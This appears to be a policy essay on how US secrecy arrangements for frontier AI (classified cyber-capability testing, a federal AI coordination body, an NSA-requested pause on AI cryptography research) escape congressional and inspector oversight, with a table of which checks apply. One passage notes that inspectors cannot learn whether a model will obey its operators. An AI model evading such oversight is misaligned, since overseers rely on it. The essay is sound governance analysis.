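Both supporters and opponents of a secret project worry about concentrated power. Kokotajlo argued that secret training could give a handful of people enormous power before anyone outside knew. Harris and Harris warned that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They wanted controls similar to the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from using it unchecked, and a way to eventually share the benefits with ordinary Americans.

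The nuclear comparison doesn't help their case much. In the United States, the president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, and the chain of command mostly checks that the order is genuine.

Leaving AI with private companies could also concentrate power. Companies keep their newest models internal for months, and as those models get better at research, companies have more reason never to release them. Their executives would then hold the power without answering to voters or congressional committees.

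### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

For now the government has chosen selective classification. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standards and decides which models meet the threshold. Participating companies then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

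The program is voluntary. The order rules out mandatory licensing and requires protections for the companies' secrets. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the White House finished the testing framework on time but did not publish it, and the benchmark is classified. The administration has not said which models are likely to qualify or when testing will start. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

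Hiding the test questions makes sense, since attackers could use them to measure and improve their own tools. The need to hide the appeals process or the agencies' roles is less clear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and submitted joint comments, so the largest companies influenced rules that smaller ones could not read. Companies may also feel unable to refuse, because the government buys AI, controls exports, and issued the directive that briefly shut down two Anthropic models that June.

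On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a company could appeal. They suggested putting anything sensitive in a classified annex.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint research centers it already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the testing standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they could more easily resist pressure from companies than from the government.

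### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The group had 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role.

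Despite its name and leader, the Super Intelligence Force is not a secret AI project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory, and officials do not present it as a regulator. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that it has told AI companies to report incidents. It is also expected to examine how incident reporting now works, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

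According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September have since promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also wanted an independent committee overseeing the teams to meet by January 31, 2027. The auditors could become a real check, but the companies choose and pay them.

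### The encryption findings of late 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In late 2026 AI companies reported two kinds of discovery about its weaknesses, and the public learned the details of one but almost nothing about the other.

Anthropic used unreleased models to find a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a newer method meant to resist quantum computers. The finding was first disclosed at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Rumors then spread that AI had broken the encryption banks use. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the government before publishing on November 30. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026),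 three reviewers called the attack completely impractical. It would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

Two days later the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A U.S. official said this warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, and would not name the companies responsible (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

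On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. OpenAI had reportedly already isolated this research within the company, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*.

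If the reports are right, Anthropic decided to publish the lattice attack, while the companies and the NSA together kept the other discovery secret. The NSA apparently made a request, and there is no public sign of a legal order. The resulting team would work much like a compartment, with few members, one subject and a supervising government agency, but nobody has said whether any special access program (SAP) rules apply to it.

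Secrecy has a clear benefit here because replacing encryption takes years, and publishing a working attack would immediately help criminals. But the secret has spread beyond the NSA and the companies that made the discovery. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said his company had been briefed on "something" but could not give details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

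Secrecy harms everyone who has to act without knowing why. In its guidance, the NSA lists encryption methods to remove but doesn't say whether anyone has weakened them. When Anthropic published its attack, outside experts could judge the danger within hours and explain that a fairly simple change to related methods would protect them. Nobody without access can do that for the other discovery. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break encryption, because surviving such attempts is the only reason to trust it. A long pause would remove two of the strongest attackers, while foreign teams could continue.

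### Which checks would apply

The checks on SAPs would not automatically cover all three arrangements:

| Check | Government-run project | Secured private labs | Selective classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | Exists | Exists only for work under a government SAP | Exists if the tests are a SAP; needed for requests to companies |
| Annual review | Exists for a SAP | Exists only for work under a government SAP | Needed for test thresholds and withheld results |
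| Inspectors | Exist | Exist for classified contracts; needed for private work | Exist for the agency; needed for its dealings with companies |
| Protected reporting of wrongdoing | SAP channels exist | SAP channels cover contract work; needed for the rest | Needed for company staff |

A government-run project would start with the most checks. Some members of Congress would have to hear of it before it began, whichever agency ran it. But if the project were a Pentagon special access program, the Secretary of Defense could waive the detailed reports, leaving at most a dozen legislators to oversee a project that might give its owner a lasting military advantage. The legal requirement for annual reports on these programs also seems to have lapsed in 2021, so Congress would need to restore it.

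At private labs, government checks would apply to the work the government pays for. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on AI, including $100 million from a SAP contract. Government inspectors would cover the contract, which is 0.5 percent of the spending, but could miss a model built with the other 99.5 percent. Congress could close this gap by making clearances and intelligence support conditional on inspections, yearly reports on internal models and a protected way for staff to raise concerns.

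Even the existing checks mostly concern cost and security. An inspector can confirm that a SAP stores its documents properly without learning whether an AI model will obey its operators. Any of the three arrangements would therefore need technical evaluators with access to the models from the start and the right to warn Congress directly. Otherwise it would depend on the project's managers to report problems.

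Selective classification would change the companies' work the least, but it would need new checks of all four kinds. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who believed that the NSA was hiding a dangerous encryption flaw for too long would have no obvious official to tell. Congress could have the intelligence agencies' inspectors general hear such complaints, and require officials to renew their justification for withholding each discovery after a fixed period. One year would be a sensible starting point, since another country's AI might well find the same flaw by then.
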